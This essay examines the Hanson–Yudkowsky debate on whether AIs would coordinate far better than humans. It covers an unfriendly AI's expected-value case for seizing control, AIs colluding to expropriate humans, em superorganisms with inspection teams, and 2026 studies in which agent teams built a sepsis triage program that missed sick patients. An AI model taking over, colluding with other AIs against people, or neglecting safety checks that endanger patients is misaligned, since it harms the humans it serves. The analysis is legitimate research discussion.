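# Robin Hanson's doubt that AIs will coordinate far better than humans

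## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that AIs will coordinate far better than people. He expects a future in which many AIs trade, compete and live under laws, and still have to spend resources on making and keeping deals, as people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, thinks that advanced AIs would easily reach agreements with one another and would not need to include humans. They argued about this in 2008, during a debate about how fast machines could improve themselves and whether one machine would get far ahead of all the others.

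Hanson has a doctorate in social science and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to his university page, *Robin D. Hanson*. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the journalist Horgan, Yudkowsky describes himself as a decision theorist and a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky answered each other's posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, often within a day or two. The institute later collected the exchange, with both men's comments, in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

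Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that few developments in history would match its impact. They disagreed about the chance that a single AI, written by programmers, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for their book, gives Hanson's estimate as below 1 percent and Yudkowsky's as above 10 percent. In June 2011, according to the discussion site LessWrong, they debated the same themes at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky's side led the audience vote by 45 to 40 beforehand and trailed by 32 to 33 afterwards. Hanson thought the result probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

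### Coordination, ems, foom and singletons

Agents coordinate when they choose actions that fit together, so that all or most of them do better than they would by acting separately. Suppose six households share a private road full of potholes. Mending it costs $6,000 and is worth $2,000 to each household, or $12,000 in total, so the repair would leave them $6,000 better off as a group. Someone still has to collect quotes and call a meeting. The household nearest the main road drives over the fewest potholes and wants to pay less. Someone has to check that the money arrives and that the builder does the work, and if one family never pays, the other five must decide whether to sue a neighbour. Coordination costs are the effort of finding a deal, dividing its gains, checking that everyone keeps it and punishing breaches. If these costs exceed the $6,000 surplus, the road stays as it is, although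 every household wants it mended.

Hanson often reasons about ems. An em is software that emulates a particular human brain, and its owner could copy it, save it and run it at different speeds. Hanson thought ems would probably arrive before AI that programmers write by hand, while Yudkowsky thought the reverse.

In the debate, "foom" means a very fast rise in AI capability through self-improvement. A foom is local if one system does it alone and nonlocal if many AIs rise together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" means a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a single AI or a world government.

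### One AI with the choice to trade or take over

Yudkowsky bases his case for a local foom on feedback. Natural selection designed the human brain, and people have used their brains to produce tools and sciences, but they have not yet used those sciences to redesign the brain. An AI that understood its own code could rewrite it, use the better version to look for further improvements, and repeat. Hanson took him to mean that an unnoticed AI could become strong enough to take over the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky answered in "What I Think, If Not Why" that the core of his argument did not depend on that speed and would still hold if the foom took two years. At either speed, an AI that far ahead would not need to coordinate with other AIs.

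Hanson objected to this picture in "Total Tech Wars", a post of 29 November 2008. By total war he meant a conflict in which each side believes that the other is bent on complete victory and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. This belief is self-fulfilling, because a group that expects total war has reason to wage one. Every large technology creates winners and losers, so anyone can frame it as a total war. Hanson conceded that the framing might sometimes fit. If one group made the last breakthrough in brain emulation when computers were already cheap, it could gain enormous wealth, and if it saw itself at war, it might turn that lead into an overwhelming military advantage. But most conflicts in modern societies take place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely use their gains to hurt others. Hanson argued that anyone who expects AI to be different has to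 explain why.

In the comments, Yudkowsky replied by imagining an unfriendly AI, roughly one whose goals give no weight to human welfare, that has just gained a decisive lead. It gets 10 units of value if it shares its technology and trades, and 1,000 if it takes over the universe, so by simple decision theory it should take over. The numbers are only illustrative, but the conclusion does not depend on certain success. If failure brought nothing, even a one-in-fifty chance of winning would be worth 20 units, twice the value of trade.

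Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic but objected to an earlier step. He agreed that an "unfriendly" AI would of course fight if the word meant an AI that sees itself in a total war. But he argued that people can make any technology winner-take-all just by expecting others to treat it that way, so this effect cannot show that AI is special. Yudkowsky would need "a damn good additional argument" to show that AI surpassed every earlier technology in this respect.

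Yudkowsky had distinguished three cases in the same thread. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody can take everything, even if competitors share nothing. In the second, progress is steeper, and a competitor who hoards discoveries pulls ahead as its gains compound, while open trade would have kept everyone roughly level. He argued that self-fulfilling expectations matter only in this second case, where he thought nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) probably belonged. He placed AI in the third case, where one more discovery can give its finder the option of taking over, however freely everyone had traded until then. The 10 and the 1,000 concern what an AI would choose once it had that option, so they cannot settle whether such discoveries exist.

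The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky wrote that some possible minds could gain the power to rule and still not kill, starve or reprogram anyone. He added that a singleton doesn't have to come from one machine's sudden lead. It could also be a federated world government with its own military, or a kind of operating system for the galaxy whose master account is controlled by an 80 percent vote. If no mind could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would want ems to set up a constitution of this sort under majority control.

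Yudkowsky wanted a singleton because the alternative alarmed him more. He thought that a universe of many powers, each able to attack any other, would put its resources into defence and deterrence. Its inhabitants would race to strip the stars of usable matter and energy, a prospect he took from Hanson's own papers, and nobody could stop an owner of computers from torturing the minds that ran on them. Hanson replied that people might want a singleton if they could choose its kind, but that he was wary of the war that creating one might require. He added that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions, but he did not accept them.

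### Why Hanson expects many interdependent AIs

In "Friendliness Factors", posted on 16 November, Hanson had asked what makes the best competitor in a race beat the rest by a wide margin. The gap widens with unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when firms buy inputs from each other, because the winner's gains then flow to its suppliers too. It also narrows when knowledge leaks, and shared standards help rivals use it.

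The form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have eliminated all trace of any other, but farming and industry produced much smaller gaps between those who started first and those who followed. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added several, including the ability to make and keep binding agreements to share the proceeds of a risky venture, which would leave competitors less unequal afterwards. But he put most weight on how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further.

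Hanson's test case for that kind of feedback was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. In "Friendly Teams", Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, not just a few key ones, and that these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

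Hanson still held this view in 2019, when the research group AI Impacts interviewed him for *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that the best locomotives had improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small fraction of the total improvement. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, looked to him like a jump, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

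Hanson also doubted a local foom because it would require one project to outgrow the rest of the world while drawing little from it. "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay he excerpted during the debate, argues that futurists expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. They picture space colonies, factories and thinking machines that make nearly everything they need. Yet hardly anyone wants to build self-sufficient colonies in Antarctica or under the sea, which would be easier to build than colonies in space. Small isolated groups grow more capable over time, but small groups that trade with the world stay far ahead of them. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does its hard calculations on its own chips instead of sending them to distant specialists, even though sending information costs almost nothing. He granted that this proved nothing about factories.

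His more serious objection was that AIs with different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned. Two of them might see the same apple and each store the idea of it in a form the other could not read. An improvement made in one AI would therefore stay there. Hanson answered in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies nearly always begin in a wide variety of styles and then converge on common standards, because loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that pool their improvements.

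All this evidence comes from past innovations, and none of them involved a tool that redesigned its own designer. Hanson conceded in a 2013 post, "Foom Debate, Again", that an AI's ability to alter its own mind would be a new factor. But he wrote that dozens of new factors have come and gone over the past few million years, while the overall growth rate has made a sudden, lasting jump only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. This record makes a single runaway AI look unlikely, but doesn't rule it out.

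### What changes when there are many AIs

A world of many AIs is not automatically safe for people. In a comment on his own post "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky warned that unfriendly AI projects might advance at the same pace, trade with each other, "come to their own compromise" and then consume the living world together. Humans would gain little from AIs freely exchanging ideas, because humans cannot install the improvements in their own brains. He later compared humans to a country that no one can invest in and that cannot adopt any of the new technologies.

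Coordination becomes decisive if we extend Yudkowsky's illustration to ten equally strong AIs, none of which can take over alone. An equal split of the 1,000 units would give each AI 100, ten times what it would get from trade. But the AIs now face the same problem as the six households. They must agree on a plan and on the shares, and each must trust the others not to sell the plan to the humans or to seize everything once the humans are gone. If reaching agreement and guarding against betrayal would use up more than 90 units per AI, trade is the better choice. If it would use up almost nothing, humans are in the same danger as before. Yudkowsky said he feared a nonlocal foom because AIs would have no trouble agreeing to cut humans out of their legal systems. Hanson replied that AIs would need the same legal institutions to keep peace among themselves.

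People who share Yudkowsky's fear may have any of three claims in mind:

- (a) AIs will coordinate better than humans do.
- (b) AIs will coordinate better with one another than with humans.
- (c) AIs will coordinate so well that they act as one agent.

Better coordination among AIs need not hurt anybody. If AIs made contracts cheaper to write and check, and people could sign the same contracts, people would share in the gain. AIs could shut humans out only if they could strike bargains that humans could not join or block. Speed alone might let them do this. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky doubted that any mind thinking at close to computer speed would spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to a human to get back a slow and probably wrong answer. And if AIs acted as one agent, perhaps by merging their goals into a compromise, Hanson's many AIs would amount to a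 singleton, and one agent would again make the choice between 10 and 1,000.

Hanson can accept that AIs will coordinate somewhat better than humans while rejecting the claims that they will coordinate far better or act as a single agent. In "Are AIs Homo Economicus?", a post of 9 December 2008, he suggested that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to prove a commitment or an honest belief. He also thought that economists already understood how wholly selfish creatures could cooperate, and that such creatures would have to spend somewhat more on policing than people do, but not vastly more. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could watch all its investments at once and read the source code of its advisers, which would make policing much cheaper. But coordination takes more than checking for cheating. If the six households could read each other's minds, none of them could cheat unnoticed,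 but they would still have to settle how much the one nearest the main road should pay.

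## Whether shared law would protect humans among AIs

Hanson thinks people should care less about whether AIs share their values than about whether AIs obey the same laws. In 2009 he compared the long-run future to a foreign country where one might retire. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices, people they like and a low risk of robbery, without consulting a survey of what the locals believe. Hanson argued that humans will be in much the same position once robots are vastly more capable than people. If the robots respect property, even a small income will buy a comfortable life because the world will be so rich, though humans may not have a central place in it.

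Hanson expects AIs to respect human property because they will need laws about who owns what among themselves. They will want different things, and settling every dispute by force would be ruinous. If the same laws also cover humans, a group of AIs that robbed humans would show every other AI that property lasts only until a strong enough group wants it. Each AI would then have a selfish reason to oppose the robbery, even if humans no longer produced anything useful.

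Such laws protect only people who own something. In his 2023 Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson wrote that if AIs suddenly came to dominate the economy, people who owned AIs, or the land, energy, patents and hardware that AIs need, would do well. Almost everyone else would no longer be able to earn a living wage, and without enough charity most humans might starve. He proposed insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of these assets if AI suddenly took most jobs.

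### The exchange of December 2008

Yudkowsky wrote in "True Sources of Disagreement" that Hanson expected humans to be safe under a legal system that had grown out of today's, because AIs would fear losing their own legal protections if they joined forces to break it. Hanson listed several corrections beneath the post, but none concerned this description. Yudkowsky himself expected a very different outcome.

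A commenter on "Are AIs Homo Economicus?", discussing how easily AIs could police their dealings, wrote that they would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". Hanson replied only to another part of the comment, about AIs improving their own hardware and software.

He was more specific in "Two Visions Of Heritage", posted the same day. He thought future societies would not enforce every claim inherited from the past. Nobody today enforces a system in which a few consortiums own every word and charge for each use. Similarly, nobody would enforce a future system that gave most income to a few "ancients", his name for people who live on from our time. But limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, would probably survive because everyone would need them to keep the peace. Through these rights, even unproductive ancients would receive a tiny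 fraction of an enormous income.

Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would get rid of the first kind of system, what they would be thinking, and how they would replace it. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about rebellion against legacies. The question was awkward for him because AIs that could organise to cancel a large human claim might also be able to cancel a small one.

### When robbing humans would pay

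An example with invented numbers shows why AIs might treat the two claims differently. Suppose humans own 2 percent of all wealth and AIs own 98 percent. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it in proportion to their existing wealth, each AI becomes about 2 percent richer. But the seizure could also set off a general breakdown of property in which each AI loses half its wealth. An AI that cares only about its expected wealth does better by leaving humans alone if the chance of a breakdown is above about 4 percent, the point at which the possible gain and loss balance.

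More generally, if humans own a share *h* of wealth and an AI would lose a fraction *L* of its wealth in a breakdown, AIs gain from seizing human wealth only if the chance of a breakdown is below *h*/*L*. If *L* is one half and humans own 20 percent of wealth, this limit is 40 percent. If humans own more than half, the AIs would gain even if a breakdown were certain. So Hanson can consistently expect AIs to reject a law that gives most income to ancients but keep one that gives ancients a very small share.

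The same formula suggests that the transition could be more dangerous than the world after it. Humans own nearly everything today. While their share remained large, fear of a breakdown would do little to protect them, and they would have to rely on AIs being too weak or too friendly to take that share.

Losses from fighting would help protect humans. If humans could destroy half of their property before losing it, the AIs would gain only 1 percent of the original wealth by taking the rest, and a roughly 2 percent chance of breakdown would be enough to deter them.

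*The case for AI property rights* (2026), by Guive Assadi, uses Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921 as evidence of how large the losses from a breakdown might be. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned farm produce and abolished private trade. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, according to figures Assadi gave in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. War caused part of this collapse, but the figures make a loss of half seem plausible. They are weaker evidence of how likely a breakdown would be, because the Bolsheviks took farms and factories from people who were still running them, whereas seizing the savings of people who no longer worked might not alarm anyone else.

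Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how likely a breakdown is. If AIs could all trust that humans would be the only victims of a seizure, the chance of a breakdown might fall to 1 percent. Each AI would then expect to lose half a percent of its wealth and gain about 2 percent, so it would expect to profit from the seizure.

### Whether AIs could single out humans

Assadi compares humans among AIs to Alaskans among Americans. Alaska's property, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because seizing Alaskans' property would destroy trust in property everywhere, since any other group might be next.

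Filan objected that he and an Alaskan are in similar positions, whereas humans who produced nothing would differ from AIs who did all the work. AIs could adopt a rule that took property only from those who do nothing useful, and a working AI would have no obvious reason to feel threatened by it.

Assadi answered that AIs become obsolete too. An early model might work for years, save its wages and then find that newer models had made it useless. It would be in the same position as the humans, so it should oppose any rule that lets useful AIs or people rob obsolete ones. Hanson had used a similar example in Quillette, where he wrote that most working adults today could try to kill all the retirees and take their savings. He argued that a first grab of this kind is hard to coordinate and makes later ones easier, so the people who start it should fear becoming targets themselves.

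The comparison with retirees is weaker than it looks, because nearly every worker expects to grow old and no AI expects to become human. Assadi's point about obsolete AIs partly answers this objection, but only if AIs expect to outlive their usefulness. An AI might never expect that if it or its owners could keep upgrading it. Filan suspected that AIs would be easier to upgrade than people, since designers could build them to be upgraded.

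In reply, Assadi also imagined the most advanced AIs doing 60 percent of the work and never expecting to become obsolete, while lesser AIs did the other 40 percent. If the advanced AIs robbed the humans, he said, the lesser ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan answered that the advanced AIs could seize the lesser AIs' computers and run more copies of themselves. He noted that states have less to gain from conquest because they can't turn captured land into copies of themselves. Assadi thought the lesser AIs might wreck their computers first, since computers are much easier to destroy than land. Both men called it an open question whether computers would still be much easier to destroy once they were worth far more.

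AIs' fear of being next protects humans best when there are many kinds of AI, with unequal abilities and uncertain futures, and the stronger kinds still need work that the weaker ones do. The protection is weakest when one kind dominates and can replace the others.

### The example of European colonisers

Yudkowsky's conclusion may not require AIs to coordinate any better than people do. European powers fought one another for centuries and still divided up other peoples' land, using only human abilities to make and keep agreements. Taking that land did not destroy property law at home. AIs that coordinated only this well could rob humans and go on honouring each other's claims, as long as they coordinated better with one another than with humans.

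Assadi replies that conquerors have seldom taken everything. On AXRP he said that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. The early Mongol rulers planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to tax it instead. These examples offer limited reassurance to humans who produce nothing, because the Mongols spared people who could pay taxes, and the Spanish kept local nobles to make the country easier to run.

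Assadi considers Tasmania the closest case to total expropriation that might have made economic sense for the conquerors. After rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, its small population gradually lost much of its technology. British settlers killed many of the Tasmanians in the nineteenth century and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where they died out. Assadi stresses that the technology gap was enormous and that the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the settlers could negotiate. He expects AIs to develop more gradually, alongside humans and within the same system of property.

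The Cherokees came closer to meeting Hanson's conditions. They had treaties with the United States government, and under a policy that Thomas Jefferson favoured they had adopted modern farming and a system of government like the American one. White settlers still moved onto their land, and Andrew Jackson's administration sent the Cherokees to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even for the Americans' own interests, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American offers and fight. Americans fought longer wars as a result, but their own property system survived. The treaties had not given Cherokee property the same legal status as everyone else's.

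Assadi described Jefferson's policy as a half-forced sale that would have left the tribes with perhaps a tenth of their land. He agreed with Filan that it was economically rational, though he did not call it just. Similarly, AIs might find it worthwhile to take most of what humans have, even if never all of it.

Filan also worried that, with many AIs around, each might have a small chance, say 0.5 percent, of trying to take human property, and that one attempt could weaken everyone's reasons for restraint. If 200 groups of AIs each independently had that chance, the probability that at least one would try is about 63 percent. Assadi thought other AIs might step in to protect the system, as the United States should have done with the settlers.

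### Keeping humans and AIs under one law

Hanson's remedy is to make the line between humans and AIs hard to draw. His 2010 post *Seek Peace, Not Values* answered the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that powerful AIs with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson accepted that robots, like foreign nations, might wage war or steal. But he argued that people keep the peace with distant foreigners mainly by making commitments and monitoring important acts, and rely little on sympathy or shared values. He advised humans to live intermingled with robots, so that many natural alliances would include both. He also advised that the two groups settle disputes through the same institutions, with as few formal differences in treatment as possible.

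He repeated this advice in a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the danger from AI. Hanson said one of the biggest risks was that people would see AIs as a separate category and build separate legal, financial and political systems for them. AIs would then have fewer ties to humans and less reason to hold back once they were stronger. Shapira said the rule of law had not protected his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson replied that laws can change suddenly, so anyone planning to retire in a country needs to estimate how well its laws will hold over the long term. Shapira later objected that a retiree can choose another country, but humans could not leave a world run by AIs.

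A state may single out a group even when its members have lived among everyone else under the same laws, as Nazi Germany did with Jews. Assadi describes Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and accepted discrimination against Jews, seeing no danger to his own group. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. Assadi takes this as a reason to defend other people's rights before losing one's own.

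### Giving AIs something to lose

Hanson's argument requires AIs to have legal protections they would fear losing, and at present they have none. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, point out that the law treats AI systems as the property of the companies that make them. They propose that AIs able to pursue long-term goals on their own should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already do.

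They support the proposal with a simple game between humans and AIs, with payoffs given in a 2024 preprint of the article. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000 units of value. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Attacking is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does, although both would be better off at peace. A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

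Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. Humans might supply computing power, for instance, in return for a vaccine designed by an AI. In the model, each such trade gives both sides 3 units, and they can repeat it for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 units, slightly more than it could have gained if it alone had attacked. But if one side expects the other to attack, its best response is still to attack too, so peace also depends on the players trusting each other's intentions.

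The result also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and write that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000 units, and attacking remains more attractive.

Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable even if AIs were better at every task. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because doing the job itself would use chips it wanted for other purposes. But if it were short of energy, which humans also need to live, it would gain more by taking over the power supply and letting them starve. Hanson's argument would apply even if humans had nothing to trade, since it relies on the AIs' need for protection from one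 another.

In Quillette, Hanson also favoured leaving AIs free. He warned that enslaved AIs might revolt and cause great destruction. He also thought that owning them would bring little profit, because AIs are easy to copy and competition would hold their wages near the minimum they need to keep running. Low wages, however, could weaken the protection that he expects from property law. Suppose the AIs in the earlier illustration divided human wealth equally instead of in proportion to what each had. An AI with a hundredth of the average wealth would then roughly triple what it owned, and it might lose very little in a general breakdown because it had almost no savings. It would still value laws that protected its existence.

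Assadi told Filan that he estimated the chance of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He thinks much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one AI gets so far ahead that it can do everything alone. AIs that could verify each other's promises by reading source code might also need less law, and the computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that AIs able to merge would not need it at all. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to reproduce, because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have enough reason to keep the peace with humans.

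## Whether copies with shared values coordinate cheaply

The worry about copies predates Salib and Goldstein's proposal. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the institute Yudkowsky cofounded, argued that competition among ems would favour superorganisms, by which he meant groups of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. Such a group could coordinate without courts or contracts, because its members would want the same things.

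### How a superorganism would work

A superorganism starts from one em whose loyalties it has checked. It makes copies, puts them through psychological tests and staged situations, and watches their software directly. Every new copy begins with the same motives, so the results apply to all of them. A copy might still change its mind as it gains experience, so each one agrees to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by a fresh copy from the same saved state.

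The same method raises output, because people work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. A superorganism could save an em at its best hour, start a copy for each short job, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks under an hour. The group could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Ems who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

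Some people might accept these terms. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, if a copy from the night before lived on. Others might accept deletion as soldiers accept the risk of death. A few willing people would be enough, because each could be copied any number of times. Once competition had pushed wages down to the cost of running an em, a group with even a modest advantage could outbid other ems for computers, which those ems could then no longer afford to run on.

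Shulman gives a starker example from war, in which one power can destroy another with a surprise attack, but retaliation will kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. Individuals who valued their own lives would see this as a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism would see it as a temporary loss of staff. It would need between three and four doublings to recover its numbers, and Shulman thought an em economy might double in weeks.

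Shulman also explained how superorganisms with different aims might keep a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would search everyone's territory for violations. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and their teams would regularly reset them to an earlier saved state so they could not carry secrets home. He thought scaling up this method could produce a singleton, which might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, but could also end a ruinous competition in which ems altered their own minds to keep up.

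### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in October 2011 with a post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepted that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubted that shared values would produce them. He wrote that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". For example, two rescuers who care equally about a lost hiker may still both search the same valley and leave the next one unsearched.

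He also doubted that values would stay the same across a large group. He thought Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that could be copied into every part of a large system with almost no effort. But when parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Hanson pointed out that strong loyalty has arisen mainly on small scales, both in evolution and in human organisations. Values are more uniform within one brain than within a species, and within a firm than within a nation.

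Shulman's regular deletions would limit this drift, but Hanson thought they would also limit learning. Suppose one copy of an em spends a year in engineering and another spends it in law. There may be no easy way to combine what they learned in one brain. A group that insists on one standard version must choose between them or train a generalist, who may be worse at each job than the specialist. Shulman's plan lets the group save a new version after training, but if a thousand copies each make a different discovery, the best performer's brain contains only one of them, and the group has to pass on the rest by ordinary teaching.

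Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains more easily. An em could agree, before copying itself, that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to run. The copy would remember making the deal. This would still need some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than selecting for people devoted to a superorganism. Ems would need property law anyway to protect them from other ems, so applying it among copies of one em would take little extra effort.

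This answers Shulman's point about deletion better than his point about piracy. Shulman argued that the incentive to copy a valuable em illegally would be larger than for any software today, because em labour would make up so much of a firm's costs. A superorganism could sell its members' work and trust them not to multiply without permission. Hanson quoted this passage but gave no separate reason to think courts could stop the piracy.

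In an addition to the post, Hanson conceded that if training is expensive, it makes sense to train one em intensively and copy it for every job of that kind. These workers would find it easier to share values, and so could "coordinate a bit better". He saw no particular reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. He thought Shulman had shown at most that em organisations would be somewhat larger than today's, not that one would encompass a civilisation.

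Shulman's route to a singleton does not require everyone to share values, because it relies on inspection teams that let groups with different values trust one another. Hanson's post did not discuss these teams. Even if inspection took few resources, the superorganisms would still have to bargain over the treaty's terms.

### Clans in *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes in detail how copies would live together. He expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans, each made up of all the copies of one original human. Ems would trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins. Clans would therefore borrow money, bear legal liability and negotiate wages as units, and they would discourage their members from arguing or competing with one another.

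Hanson also accepts much of Shulman's system of work. In his scenario, short-lived copies called spurs do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur ends or retires by the end of that day. This cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although the em loses the chance to learn from the task. Ems regard the end of a spur as something they have chosen not to remember, rather than as death. Employers may also copy whole teams that work well together. Firms are larger and better managed than today's, and a clan may buy a share in a firm so that each has more reason to trust the other.

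Spurs also make checking easier. A police spur can examine private records and report only the crimes it finds. Two ems can each put a spur into a sealed "safe", where one spur tells the other a secret and only a yes or no comes out. An em can thus learn whether it would agree if it knew the other's secret, without learning the secret itself.

Clans still compete because these gains are largest within a clan, and ems must also work and govern alongside other clans. Ems who favour their own clan can damage a firm more than people who hire relatives do today, so firms need strong rules against nepotism. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high costs from lobbying and changes of policy.

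Loyalty within clans would not end this. Suppose three clans must divide 90 units by majority vote. Clans A and B agree to take 45 each. Clan C then offers B 50 and keeps 40, which both prefer. Clan A, left with nothing, offers C 50 and keeps 40. Perfect trust within each clan reduces the number of bargainers to three, but whatever the split, some pair of clans can always find another that they both prefer and have the votes to pass.

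Hanson also argues, in the chapter *Rules*, that ems should be keener than people to have laws that work, because stronger competition increases the gains from cheating as well as from honest success when enforcement is weak. He does not rule out war. He thinks poverty makes ems more likely to fight and age makes them less likely to, while large cities may mean fewer small wars but more big ones. A worldwide agreement to limit copying could keep wages up, but Hanson thinks the surveillance it would need is hard to manage. Shulman had proposed using trusted copies for that surveillance, perhaps one for every other resident.

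The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, reviewed the book harshly for Econlib (2016). He granted that brain emulation would work but thought Hanson did not reason rigorously from that premise. In a shorter Econlib post, Caplan objected that the whole analysis tacitly assumes ems are just as human as we are. He argued that a writer who was undecided about that would have spent about half the book on biological humans, whereas Hanson spent about 2 percent.

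Hanson's predictions about clans may survive this objection, since ems could behave like people whether or not they have inner lives. But the neglect of humans matters to the dispute with Yudkowsky. If 1,000 clans trust their own members deeply and already discriminate against less common clans, Hanson needs to explain why they would keep respecting the property of humans, who belong to no clan. He answers with the argument from shared law, which depends on the clans remaining rivals.

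The drawbacks the book describes may also apply only to ems. On The Jim Rutt Show, the host pointed out that ems would communicate mostly in human language, while designers of other kinds of AI expect their systems to exchange large structures of knowledge directly. If those systems could do so, specialised copies might combine what they had learned, and the trade-off Hanson describes between shared values and innovation would be much less severe.

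### Copies of one model at work

Today's AI agents provide a rough test of these ideas, because a company can run thousands of them from one trained model. They start with the same dispositions, though their instructions may give them different goals. Even so, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, teams of agents typically process three to ten times as much text as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra text comes from giving several agents the same background, exchanging messages and summarising work for the next agent.

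Copies can fail to coordinate because they are alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one job to finish before a deadline. In the last round of one version, nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose between a server with room for six jobs and another with room for two, having just learned that the larger server had recovered from a failure. All nine chose the larger server in all 24 trials, so only six jobs finished and the smaller server went unused. An agent that expected this could have chosen the smaller server and been certain to finish its job. When the researchers gave agents different numbers, with no instruction about how to use them, copies of two other models spread out and finished more jobs.

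The agents in that experiment each pursued their own job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested copies that worked towards a common goal, which is closer to Shulman's case. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all using the same Anthropic model. In one task, they built a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis, which would already cost $1,080 per patient. The researchers compared the teams' choices with those of one agent working alone.

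Greater capability did not reliably help copies act as one copy would. Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, produced programs that caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17.

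Much of the trouble in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely than a single agent to test the whole, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to repair it. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours statistically, the single agent's average lead fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation fit the news task less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead and circulating a written safety specification brought the sepsis teams up to the single agent's level.

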